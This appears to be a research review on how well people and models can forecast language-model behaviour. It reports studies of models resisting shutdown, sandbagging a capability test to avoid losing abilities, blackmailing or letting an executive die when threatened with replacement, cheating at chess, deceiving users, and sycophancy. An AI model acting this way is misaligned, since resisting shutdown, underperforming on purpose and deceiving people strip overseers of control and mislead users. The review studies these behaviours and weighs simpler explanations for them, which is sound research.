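The 7% is lower than it might have been because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if Gemini's very next action was to ask for another problem. They counted trying to submit answers early as resistance. The third prompt both put shutdown first and told the model to keep asking for problems. They added the second instruction because in some runs Gemini had stopped doing anything, apparently believing that this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from explaining how to comply.

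Each rate for Gemini comes from 1,000 runs, which is enough to rule out a strong desire to survive but not rare resistance. If Gemini resisted in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If it resisted in 0.1% of runs, the chance would be 37%.

Gemini's written reasoning suggests another explanation. In 33% of the runs where it did not comply with the original prompt, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. With the warning added, far fewer runs were noncompliant, but this share rose to 89%. In the discussion below the post, a co-author compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might reasonably conclude that the real puzzle is how to take the key anyway.

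Palisade's researchers tested their own clearer instructions. According to Live Science, these mostly reduced resistance but did not eliminate it, and in one version Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade thought reinforcement learning had most likely taught some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions. Neither group, then, thinks a desire to survive is the main explanation.

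*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a later version of Palisade's study, with 13 models. Without any instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted it in 88–95% of runs. When the user's message included an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the message added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% when the message put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

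Ambiguity is a poor explanation for the 67%, because that wording left little room for doubt. A desire that only the most emphatic instruction can override is a better explanation. It could be a desire to finish the problems or to survive. Shutting Grok 4 down after it had finished the problems, as in the last row of the table, would help to tell which.

Palisade also found that models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt rather than the user's message. None of the three explanations predicts this, so a forecaster would have to learn it from earlier runs.

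### Looking for a weaker desire to survive

Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that models may have a mild preference for survival that instructions easily outweigh. One commenter on their post argued that such a conflict explains the results better than ambiguity does. The commenter thought the model realizes that staying on would help it reach its goal, but gives more weight to an explicit instruction. One of the post's authors replied that such reasoning about the task at hand is enough to explain the results, and that the results are not evidence of a drive that carries over to other tasks.

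Neither the author nor the commenter expected that a general reminder to obey the user's intent would stop the resistance, though the author attributed this to the strangeness of the situation. They disagreed more about future models. The commenter expected resistance to reappear wherever the prompt failed to mention it, especially after more training on long tasks. The author was more hopeful that general rules in a system prompt would work.

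A weak desire should be easier to detect when no task or instruction competes with it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has models judge whether a new system should replace an old one, based on both systems' benchmark scores. Each model sometimes plays the old system and sometimes the new one. The self-preservation rate is roughly how often a model's verdict changes to favor the system it is playing.

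| Added to the prompt | Qwen Instruct | Qwen Thinking | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% | 54.8% |
| "You are a honest, helpful and harmless assistant" | 77.4% | 35.3% | 48.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% | 36.5% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% | 56.7% |

The third row fits a desire to survive if a model regards a fine-tuned successor as partly itself. But fine-tuning also makes the upgrade sound more routine, which could weaken the case for keeping the old system. Researchers could separate these explanations by describing an equally routine upgrade to a system unrelated to the old one. A general desire to survive also doesn't explain why mentioning an evaluation lowers the rate so much in only one of the three models.

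Other changes to a prompt are even less informative. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) reports that under pressure to survive, every model made risky choices more often when the prompt included a statement that fulfilling the model's mission was the most important thing. The paper interprets the added statement as strengthening the models' self-preservation, but a desire to finish the task predicts the same increase. An October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, concludes that the evidence can't yet distinguish self-preservation from simpler patterns triggered by a scenario's design.

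Researchers sometimes name a new motive before testing simpler ones. Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers found models acting to protect other models from shutdown and suggested that this might be "something resembling AI solidarity". If so, a model should protect another model more than it protects an ordinary program equally useful to the task.

### Several motives at once

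The shutdown case was relatively simple because one change removed nearly all the resistance. Aditya and Gerson investigated a harder case, in which Kimi K2.5 had to improve a fictional company's email to investors. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client, in Myanmar, used its product for mass surveillance. The model added a warning about this to the email in 65% of runs, but never added one when the review contained nothing alarming.

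The model might have been concerned about ethics, the law, the investors' money or the company's reputation. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when Aditya and Gerson removed several possible motives together.

The model also disclosed the problem at different rates to different recipients: in 88% of emails to the company's board, but in only 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. This result was less expected, because a forecaster who attributed a general desire to expose wrongdoing to the model would have predicted that it would tell the reporter and the regulator most often. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the recipient's financial stake in the company also affects whether the model discloses the problem.

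Testing one motive at a time can miss some motives. If either of two concerns is enough to make a model speak up, removing one changes nothing. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect at first, but lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once several other motives had been removed. The model's explanations were of limited use, as in the cases of value leakage described earlier. They included many motives at once, and the ethical concern that mattered most was not the one that appeared most often.

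A changed prompt may also remove more than the investigator intended. In a companion post, Gerson and Aditya describe an arithmetic test. According to its documentation, any model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would lose some of its abilities. DeepSeek R1 could score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. In its reasoning, it often quoted a line saying that the testers wanted to find out whether it could be deployed, and concluded that they were asking for a low score. What looks like self-preservation may therefore have been an attempt to do what the testers wanted.

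R1's rate of low scores fell to 6.5% after one set of edits to clarify what the testers wanted, and to 4.2% after another. Clarification lowered o3's rate from 31.6% to zero. Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion explained the low scores. But one set of edits labeled the passage about consequences as something models should ignore, and the other moved it to a list of changes at the end of the file. A model that wanted to be deployed might have scored higher because it gave that threat less attention. A better test would keep the threat prominent and state plainly that the testers want the highest possible score.

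### Deception in animals and models

An intention to deceive is especially hard to establish because it depends on what the model believes and what it expects someone else to believe. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind adapt a classification of deception from research on animals. A stick insect fools predators with its body and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead only when threatened, but does so by instinct. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may be whining only because it has worked before. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs to make an opponent believe something false.

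One can test whether the dog is more like the opossum or the poker player by watching what it does when its owner is obviously skeptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. A similar test could work for a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. If the model wants to mislead her, it should change its approach when she says that she will check every answer in a textbook, but if it has only a conditioned response to her name, it should carry on as before.

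The comparison with animals has limits. Biologists distinguish innate behavior from learned behavior, but training produces both kinds of response in a model, so the distinction has no clear equivalent. Models are easier to test in one respect, because researchers can put a model in the same situation a thousand times and change a single sentence, without it remembering earlier trials as a dog would. They are harder to test in another, because a model, unlike a dog, can be asked to play a dishonest character.

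Smith, Chughtai and Nanda give an example of such role-play from an honesty test. The prompt casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility after a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but also described its rigid posture and unblinking gaze, as a novelist would. When the researchers followed prompts from this test by telling Gemini it could stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself correctly again. So we shouldn't take its lie to the President as a sign that it will lie in an ordinary report.

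A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true. When the system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, so its false answer was not a lie. Their evidence is the difference between Gemini's reactions to the two prompts, which is more informative than either answer alone.

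Conflicting instructions can produce false answers too. In another test, a user said that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help them cause serious harm, and demanded a one-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B frequently chose a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to announce it, although a less capable one might fail to hide it. Gemma may instead have combined its tendency to refuse with the demand for a single letter.

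### Anecdotes and missing controls

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted his signs. Nim's best-known "sentence" was 16 signs long but only repeated a request for an orange. The simpler explanation, that Nim kept signing until he got food, would have predicted this better than the idea that he was using grammar.

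Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes in AI research. GPT-4 became famous for hiring a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretending to be blind, but a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing. Without the full prompts, nobody can tell how much the model contributed.

They also object that many studies compare models with perfect behavior, since a model can fall short of that through error alone. One study of cheating at chess found that o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which they consider good evidence. But the study also counted some unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, and these could just have been bad moves.

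The most useful suggestion for testing motives is to compare shutdown with a conflict over something trivial. Researchers would tell a model to recommend one dessert, then give it information that another is better. If the model wavers between the desserts as often as models waver between a task and a shutdown notice, conflicting instructions are enough to explain the shutdown results, without a desire to survive. If it wavers much less, then something about shutdown itself affects how models behave.

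Summerfield and colleagues also object to words such as "pretending" and "willing". They compare a model to an actor, whose crimes on stage do not predict their behavior elsewhere. The warning is reasonable for characters in contrived scenarios, although the earlier evidence on personas suggests that some characters reappear in other settings.

Legal writers have defended the use of such words. In simulations by Anthropic, models learned that a company planned to replace them, and many then blackmailed an executive or left him to die. In a commentary on these results, LawAI argues that the threat of replacement and the incentives it creates are the best way to understand the models' behavior, without claiming that the models had "true" intentions. DeepSeek-R1 let the executive die in 94% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted its replacement. Because the same incentives led to opposite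 behavior, a forecaster would need to know more about each model than its incentives. Summerfield and colleagues add that the blackmail scenario left models no other way to achieve their goal.

Aditya and Gerson's work is a better defense of intentional language because they treat claims about motives as hypotheses and reject the ones that fail. They changed the recipient of the email to test whether Kimi K2.5 cared about investors. A list of the model's past outputs would have been enough to predict further emails to the same investors, but it would not have given them a reason to run this test.

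### Bing's Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft began testing a Bing search chatbot that was code-named Sydney and ran on an OpenAI model. In a long conversation with the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, the chatbot said that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It threatened some other users. Many people who read the transcripts wondered what the chatbot really wanted.

If Microsoft's Bing chatbot had a lasting desire for Kevin Roose's affection, it should have shown this in new conversations with him, including short ones. If their conversation had instead led it to play a character, it should have behaved normally when he asked for a restaurant recommendation. Roose had asked it about its "shadow self", the part of a personality that people hide. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model and that it sometimes reflected the tone of the questions.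 The company soon limited conversations to five turns, and such transcripts became rarer.

This favors the second explanation, but it wasn't a controlled test. Outsiders could not rerun Roose's conversation from the same point with one message changed. Bing could also search the web, so after the story became famous, a new conversation might produce Sydney again only because Bing had retrieved articles about it. A forecaster in 2023 could still have learned that long emotional conversations were more likely than short searches to produce a different character. Lu and colleagues later measured a similar drift in other models.

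### When the user changes sides

Sycophancy is a more ordinary case. Suppose a user says they dislike an idea, and the assistant agrees that it's bad. A forecaster who thinks the assistant believes this will expect it to say the same to a user who likes the idea, while one who thinks it wants to please will expect its verdict to change.

In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 600 everyday topics. They first asked each model 30 times whether something was good or bad, without stating a preference. They kept a topic only if the model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. Then, in new conversations, the user expressed a preference opposite to the model's verdict without giving an argument.

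| Model | Answers that reversed the usual verdict |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.7% |

More capable models generally reversed less often. The lowest rates may not reflect sycophancy, because a model that gives its usual verdict 80% of the time will give the other one 20% of the time anyway. But this can't explain rates near 50%. For Mistral 7B, the user's stated preference predicts the verdict slightly better than the model's own earlier answers do.

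The rates also varied by subject, from 7% for the environment and 13% for health to 39% for education. A uniform desire to please doesn't predict this variation. A model might instead treat the user's preference as a good reason to recommend a course of study but not to approve of littering. If so, it should reverse its answer less often when asked whether the course is good for people in general.

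Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, had models judge whether the person asking was at fault in 1,000 personal conflicts, each told once by each side. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother gives her own account of the same evening. Through the programming interface that developers use, DeepSeek found neither person at fault in 82.3% of the pairs. A forecaster who took its first verdict as a settled belief about the conflict would have mispredicted the second at least that often.

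A habit of answering "not at fault" would also produce this result, so it doesn't prove that DeepSeek wanted to please anyone. Having a neighbor describe the conflict would help distinguish the two explanations, because a model that favors the user should then have no reason to clear both people. Klem and Peters cite earlier work in which models' agreement with an opinion differed between "I believe" and "They believe", so it can matter whose opinion it is.

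Even when the evidence suggests that a model wants to please users, that desire may not predict other kinds of sycophancy. Klem and Peters note that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic of several models on a benchmark that measures agreement on factual questions, but as the least sycophantic on one that measures how far models protect a user's self-image. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) points out that a model can sound warm or validating without changing its judgment. A forecaster who wants to predict what the model will tell the other person in a dispute should therefore look at its verdict and ignore how sympathetic it sounds.

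Answers also differ between a company's consumer app and its programming interface. DeepSeek's app cleared both people in 43% of conflicts, about half the rate through the programming interface. Yet across the four companies' models, the apps were generally more sycophantic, for example in validating users whom other people had judged to be at fault. The largest difference multiplied the odds of a sycophantic answer by 7.56, which would raise a rate of 20% to 65%. To predict what an app will tell its users, a forecaster therefore needs to run the changed prompts in the app itself.

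## How well people and models forecast a language model's behavior

A good description of a model can still lead to bad forecasts if the person using it applies it to the wrong cases or trusts it too much. Smolin and Wilder's formula turned a stated probability directly into a predicted decision, but someone who only thinks "it believes the patient is healthy" has to work out what the model will do. Several experiments have measured how well people or other language models make these forecasts.

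### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalize from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 responses on questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

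Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, so the researchers focused on pairs that were likely to. BERT, a small language model from 2018, predicted from the text which pairs would change people's minds, with a concordance index of 0.81. A rule that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60.

People seemed to judge the model's expertise much as they would judge a person's, which sometimes misled them. Participants who saw Llama-2 70B calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic question wrong. It also kept track of soccer players swapping positions in one problem but failed at an almost identical one. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that token similarity is a better predictor of how models generalize than similarity of meaning. A forecaster who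 relied on token similarity would have had reason to doubt the arithmetic answer, but not the answer to the second soccer problem.

Vafa and colleagues then asked what happens when people use a model only for questions they expect it to get right. They scored each expectation *b*, a probability between 0 and 1, as

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *α* is the cost of relying on a wrong answer relative to the benefit of relying on a right one. A user with an *α* of 99 should rely on the model only when they are at least 99% sure of it. After rescaling, a perfect score is 1.

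| Model | Relies on it at 50% confidence | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models tested, GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. This is probably because a stronger model gets the first question right more often, which raises people's expectations for the second, even when the model is about to get it wrong. At the 99% threshold, these failures largely determine the score. However, the differences there are tiny, and the expectations came from BERT's imitation of the participants. People who knew they were using GPT-4 might also have had different expectations. The scores are now dated, but users of a model that rarely makes visible mistakes still have few chances to learn where it fails.

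### Machine, tool or companion

Descriptions of AI can change which mental states people attribute to it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, randomly assigned 470 people to watch one of three short videos or none. They based the videos on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances, presenting language models as machines that predict words, as tools with many uses, or as companions. The companion video compared a model to "a close friend who truly cares about you" (quoted in their earlier paper on the same experiment, *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*).

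Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities. The average rating was 2.76 in the group that watched the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. The companion video raised ratings for cognitive and emotional capacities, but not for physiological ones such as hunger. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in 604 new participants nine months later.

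Neither experiment measured how accurately people forecast a model's behavior. The second came closest, but its participants decided whether to accept a model's answers and did not predict them. They answered factual questions with the help of prepared answers from a fictional model called Theta, and agreed with it 74–77% of the time, whichever video they had watched. Some of Theta's answers contradicted themselves, for example by saying that people could dive at a sunken city and then that diving there was banned. Participants agreed with such answers 62% of the time overall but only 57% after the machine video, which may therefore have made people more alert to contradictions.

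The companion video is also a poor test of the intentional stance. It encouraged viewers to attribute affection to models, whereas a forecaster following Dennett would work out what a particular model ought to believe and want. A fairer test would be to tell viewers that an assistant wants to be helpful and usually believes what its prompt says.

### Do a model's explanations help?

A forecaster can also ask a model why it gave an answer, and the explanation often cites a reason or principle. To test whether such explanations help forecasters, researchers use what *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls counterfactual simulation. The forecaster sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts how the model will answer an altered version of the question.

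Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to guess GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. One alteration replaced the car in "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" with a sports car. Participants guessed before and after reading GPT-4's explanation. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct guesses out of 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

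When an altered question reversed an assumption in the original, people guessed correctly 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it, worse than tossing a coin. In another case, an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct guess to a wrong one.

Explanations helped more when the forecasters were language models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, collected answers and explanations from 18 models about subjects such as heart disease, employees leaving their jobs, and moral dilemmas. Five other models then predicted the answers to 7,000 similar cases. The measure of improvement was

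(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

On average, explanations removed 11% to 37% of errors, depending on the model being predicted. Raising accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, removes 30% of errors. In most of these cases, the patient or employee had a fixed list of characteristics, so an explanation could identify the one that mattered. Hong and Roth's participants often also had to guess which facts GPT-4 knew, which may be one reason they gained less.

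Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five forecasters to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, saying that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved. A forecaster who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would not swerve. A preference for saving women fits both choices, but a forecaster would need more cases to test for it.

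### Models that forecast themselves

A model might also forecast its own behavior better than an outsider can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own short answers, such as the second character or whether it would choose the option that brings more wealth. They also trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama's answers. On new sets of questions, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting itself was 49.4%, compared with 36.6% for Llama.

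A model may forecast its own behavior by internally computing the answer it would give and then reporting the relevant feature of that answer. This would explain why further training that changed GPT-4o's answers also changed its forecasts, even though it was never trained to forecast its new behavior. After this training, its forecasts matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7%.

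Models' advantage in predicting themselves disappeared in cases more useful to a forecaster. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a movie review they would write or the name of the main character in a story they would write. The reviews and stories may be too long for a model to work out internally before making its prediction. Llama also predicted its own sycophancy no better than GPT-4o did, with 74.5% accuracy compared with 76.5%.

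*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than another model does because the two differ in training data or in how they learn, rather than because it can introspect. The reason matters to a forecaster only if it changes when the model has this advantage.

Later results are mixed. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations removed 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more of the prediction errors than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models do have privileged access to their own tendencies, but that the ability does not transfer easily across models or tasks. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction in two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both learned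 to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behavior, and each predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own.

### Forecasts with access to the network

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether mechanistic evidence improves forecasts. They built an automated system that finds unexpected behavior in real conversations, edits the prompt and measures how often the behavior changes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread the range of a function in 26 of 30 runs when the inputs were named "max" and "min". When the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 runs.

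The forecaster, usually Claude Opus 4.8, estimated how likely it was that an edit had changed the behavior. It received either the transcript alone or the transcript and a tool for reading the model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools, including the natural language autoencoders that had described Claude's hidden suspicions. None improved the forecasts, including those made by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but explicitly connected them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

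One of the autoencoders' earlier successes, explaining why Claude unexpectedly replied in Russian, also looks less impressive now. Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone. It could do the same for the autoencoders' other three published case studies.

The test favored forecasters who had only the transcript, because editing the prompt could reveal the cause of each behavior. Similar tools have helped investigators find behaviors that researchers had trained models to hide. They may also help answer questions that changing the prompt can't settle, such as whether a model is treating a prompt as a test without saying so.

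### Ibrahim and Cheng's criticism

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, argue that researchers rely too heavily on comparisons between models and people. By their measure, the share of abstracts on language models with at least one sentence that treats a system like a person rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. They identify five assumptions behind this language and propose alternatives:

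| Area | Human-based assumption | Some proposed alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Human-like methods work best | Process text as bytes; reason in activations instead of words |
| Alignment | Models should reason about human values | Specify behavior for each role; borrow methods from control engineering |
| Evaluation | Tests for people suit models | Test weaknesses specific to models; study real use |
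| Explaining behavior | Human-like behavior calls for human-like intentions or blame | Treat it as role-play; examine the training data |
| Use | Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Offer structured inputs and guided steps |

Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to use both human comparisons and approaches that don't rely on them. They credit the comparisons with helping to inspire step-by-step reasoning.

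Their proposals for training and use are mostly about building better systems, which can succeed or fail regardless of the vocabulary forecasters use. Their point about evaluation bears directly on forecasting, and they cite McCoy and colleagues' work on likely and unlikely answers as evidence for it. Their alternative for deception departs less from the intentional stance, because a role usually has beliefs and desires too, so the alternative mainly changes which entity the forecaster attributes those beliefs and desires to.

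Researchers can arguably keep words such as "believes" and "wants" if they use them to make forecasts and then score the results, but correct forecasts may not favor an explanation based on beliefs over a rival one. For example, someone might say that Gemma believes inputs named "max" and "min" are the limits of the function's range. This predicts that the names "upper" and "lower" will cause the same mistake and that "multiplier" and "offset" won't, which is what happened. The observation that programmers often use "max" and "min" for ranges predicts the same results.

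Scoring forecasts also can't identify the ones people never made because of the vocabulary they were using. A researcher who thought only about whether GPT-4 knew a cipher would have had no reason to compare likely and unlikely sentences. So Ibrahim and Cheng's case for using several approaches remains strong even if every attribution is scored.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given forecasters intentional, statistical and mechanistic descriptions of the same model and scored their predictions on the same new prompts. Karvonen and colleagues came closest, but they compared mechanistic evidence only with the transcript. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares models' own explanations with verbal summaries of which parts of the input mattered most. Chen and colleagues varied the stance but did not ask for forecasts.

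Researchers could run the missing experiment by giving three teams the same log of an assistant's replies to users who make false claims. One team would describe the assistant's beliefs and desires, another would describe regularities in its replies, and a third, with access to the weights, would describe the computations that produce the replies. The descriptions should be equally long and finished before anyone chooses the test prompts. The researchers would then randomly give each forecaster either the log alone or the log and one description. They should recruit both people and language models as forecasters, since the two may benefit differently from the same description.

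Each forecaster would estimate the probability that the assistant agrees with a new false claim. The Brier score is a suitable measure of accuracy. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the assistant agrees, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If the assistant agrees in 30% of runs, a forecast of 30% scores an average of 0.21, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and a forecast of 90% scores 0.57. A forecaster who correctly sees that the assistant sometimes wants to please, but greatly overestimates how often it agrees, would therefore do worse than one who always forecasts 50%.

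Some test prompts should resemble the log, while others should change the subject, the task or the assistant's persona. Prompts are most informative when the descriptions imply different replies. The researchers would need roughly 1,250 independent forecasts per description to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 70% to 75%, and more if each person makes many forecasts. They should also record how long each forecast takes. An intentional description might be worth using for its speed even if its score is slightly worse, as with the simple rule used by Dennett's bettor Jones.
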